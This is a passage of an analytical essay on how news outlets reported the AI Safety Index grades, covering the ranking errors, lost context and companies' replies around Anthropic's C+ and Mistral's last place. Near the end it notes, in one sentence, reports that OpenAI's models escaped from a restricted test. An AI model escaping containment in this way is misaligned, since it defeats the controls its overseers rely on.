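AFP's July 2026 article opens by reporting both that Anthropic scored highest and that the industry was failing to combat existential threats. It later cites media reports that the US government had used Anthropic's technology in military operations in Venezuela and Iran, and notes that the Pentagon had recently banned the company over disagreements about AI safety. The short article gave readers the rank, the grade and some mixed evidence about conduct. It did not mention that Anthropic was known for safety, so readers had to compare the results with that reputation on their own.

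Axios used the grades as background in a policy story, whose main point was that the companies' voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. It reported that Anthropic came first but "received only a C+".

Axios also said the most about the graders' outlook. It reported that the Future of Life Institute had long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members shared its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, had given his own warnings at a United Nations conference in Geneva the day before the release. This background helps readers decide how much to trust the low grades, though it matters less for the ranking.

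Krishan compared Anthropic's first place with the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which the company may have contributed to. In his newsletter, he describes a "reported link" between Anthropic and the strike, a phrase the Future of Life Institute also uses, and credits the Washington Post with reporting the link first. He also reports Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand and Amodei's answer about the company's red lines.

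He then interviewed Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence for the index. She argued that Anthropic's limits cover particular uses of its models, not the outcomes. Even if Claude had made a mistake in Minab, she said, it would not have been "against the red lines". This is a substantial criticism of the limits themselves. The other four full accounts in the table of the July 2026 edition do not mention the school.

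Krishan calls Anthropic's position the contradiction at the heart of the index. It is less surprising given how little a company's military work affects its rank. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would count for 1/54 of the overall score. A company that fell from an A to an F on it would lose about 0.07 points, a fifth of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

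After Semafor's article, his still comes closest to testing a reputation. The table marks it "No" because he took the label "safest" from the ranking, not from what people already believed about Anthropic. A looser definition would include his article and raise the count from one to two.

### Errors and lost context

AFP made the clearest mistake. Its list of Chinese developers put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the Future of Life Institute's scorecard ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The list also contradicts an earlier part of the story, which placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, in seventh. NDTV repeated the error because it published the story from a syndicated feed and changed only the headline. The error doesn't affect Anthropic, but it made Z.ai, which had answered the institute's survey and avoided an overall F, appear to rank below DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, all of which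 it had beaten.

AFP also reported that all nine companies were failing on existential safety, but only six received an F, the only grade the institute calls "failing". Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D, which are still very poor grades. Krishan repeated the institute's misleading statement that no company scored above a C- in this domain.

Other distortions began in the Future of Life Institute's own summary. The institute's detailed findings quote one reviewer calling Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". The summary drops "sensible" and applies "entirely inadequate" to efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. AFP then applied the phrase to efforts "across the board".

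The same thing happened to a remark that was particularly damaging to Anthropic. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary attributed the complaint to "reviewers" and applied it to four companies, and Axios reported it that way. Krishan attached the quotation to a different subject, the companies' heavily conditional calls for a coordinated pause. Readers of either version would not learn that the reviewer had singled out the company with the best reputation. Axios followed the summary faithfully, so most of the blame lies with the summary.

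The index has no grade for military use, so any claim that it failed Anthropic on that subject would be mistaken. On the grading sheet in the report's appendix, each reviewer gives each company a single grade for all current harms, and Anthropic's average was a B-. The grading scale describes safety failures, resistance to attack and control of serious harms, but includes no guidance on how to grade a defence contract. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work in their comments.

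Two headlines about the December 2025 edition presented one part of the index, or something outside it, as the overall result. Kulp's headline refers to "an existential safety index" on which Meta, DeepSeek and xAI earned some of the worst grades possible. Existential safety is one of the index's six domains. All three companies got an F in that domain, but each got a D overall, as the article makes clear.

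The headline in The Independent is harder to defend. The article names Alibaba Cloud as the company with the lowest overall grade, but it doesn't identify the "most harmful" AI, and the index doesn't measure which one is. On current harms, the domain closest to the headline, Alibaba Cloud had a D+ that December and xAI had an F.

Semafor compared SaferAI's grades over time without telling readers that the test had changed. It wrote that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024, and that Meta had since overtaken Google DeepMind, which had previously scored twice as high. Between the two rounds, SaferAI had stopped counting research papers, which may have lowered Google DeepMind's score, though some of Meta's rise may have been real. Semafor also described a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented measures in an exemplary way, but SaferAI was grading only written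 policies.

The Voronoi chart circulated in January 2026 with the grades from July 2025, although the institute had published new ones in early December. Its headline was still correct because Anthropic remained first with a C+. But in the text, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek still had failing grades, when each had by then received a D. The chart also omitted Alibaba Cloud, which the institute had graded for the first time in December.

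Old praise can be as misleading as old criticism. According to the chart, only Anthropic had run tests of biological risk with human participants. In the July 2026 edition, the institute found that no company had run such tests for the flagship models it assessed. A date beside the grades would have warned anyone who saw the chart that summer to check whether the praise still applied.

### What companies told reporters

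The companies' replies were mostly general. When SaferAI published its July 2025 scores, Google DeepMind told TIME that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society". It also complained that SaferAI had not counted all of the company's safety work. That December, an OpenAI representative told The Independent that the company worked with independent experts to build strong safeguards and tested its models rigorously.

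A Google spokesperson pointed The Independent to the company's safety framework and its protocols for severe risks. This did not answer the criticism, because the reviewers had read that framework and given it a C+. The newspaper printed Google's and OpenAI's statements without comparing them with the relevant grades. Readers could not tell that OpenAI's B for risk assessment gave some support to its claim about testing, or that the reviewers had doubts about Google's framework.

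The Independent also asked Anthropic for comment, but none of the ten full texts in the table contains a statement from the company about its grade. Amodei's answer in Krishan's newsletter is about the strike in Iran and comes from an earlier Bloomberg interview. Anthropic could usefully have explained why it thought a C+ was too low, or which of the panel's recommendations it accepted.

After coming last in July 2026, Mistral gave the most substantial reply. It told AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach of releasing models for others to download and modify. In a statement to Axios, it argued that businesses using its models decide how to adapt them and can build in the safety controls they need. It also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and argued that open models that anyone can examine are a check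 on that power.

This objection is partly fair. One indicator under current harms is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once customers have their own copy. But this indicator can't explain Mistral's position. If all the indicators in the domain counted equally, raising this grade from an F to an A would lift Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to about 0.40, still below DeepSeek's 0.47.

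Much of the index doesn't depend on how a company releases its models. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy, or the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit, without closing its models. It could also have answered the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

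Leaving safety controls to customers is convenient for a developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has taken a similar position on military work, saying that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business", according to the institute's grading sheet. A bank that adapts a model may well understand its own risks better than Mistral does, but it is less likely to have the expertise to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

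iAfrica reported that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in Gray Swan's tracker, which uses tests that do not depend on what companies disclose. Zico Kolter, the start-up's co-founder, said that anyone hosting an open model needs to know it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. The finding weakens Mistral's general argument, but the article gives no results for Mistral's own models.

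AFP and Axios both printed Mistral's objection, which was fair to the company, but neither explained which indicators it affected, so readers had little help in judging it. Krishan raised the subject with Tegmark, who declined to speculate whether the leading companies did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been in the field longest. Both Tegmark and Nong cautioned against blaming low grades on open release, because the closed developer xAI had scored almost as badly as the open developer DeepSeek.

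### The grades in ordinary coverage

Months after the latest edition of the index, someone may be deciding whether to work for Anthropic, buy its products or invest in it. For the ratings to inform such decisions, they have to appear in everyday reporting about the company, such as profiles and funding stories. None of the fifteen items is a profile, a funding story or a legislative document, and only the Voronoi chart and the eWEEK article clearly appeared outside a release week. But searches for the index by name tend to find stories about the index and can easily miss a single sentence in a long profile, so such uses may be more common than the sample suggests.

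eWEEK offers a good model. It wrote for businesses that buy AI systems and explained that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. It gave the evidence cut-off and described the index as more useful for judging how a supplier governs itself than for ranking products. It also advised buyers to ask for current test results, independent testing where available, and explanations of any important change to a company's safety commitments. A customer who asked Anthropic for all this would learn more than the C+ could tell them, and the request would itself put some pressure on the company.

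The article was also careful about military work, presenting the criticism as the panel's assessment of changes in company policy and noting that military use alone does not make a model unsafe. It ended by directing readers to reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from a restricted test after the cut-off. Updates like this make old grades much less likely to mislead.

The grades could also help in coverage of the companies' motives. In late September 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, an Associated Press story, examined what the two companies had to gain from warning that their own systems were dangerous. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. The story also suggested that they wanted to look like cautious market leaders while seeking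 money from investors.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Both replies were relevant, but neither lets a reader compare the two companies. The July index could add that comparison, since it ranked Anthropic higher overall, gave both companies a D+ on existential safety, and found that both had weakened their pledges to pause.

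When reporters give the usual short description of Anthropic as the most safety-conscious developer, they could add that it came first of nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+. Readers would then know that an outside panel agreed with the comparison but still considered the company's safety practices mediocre.
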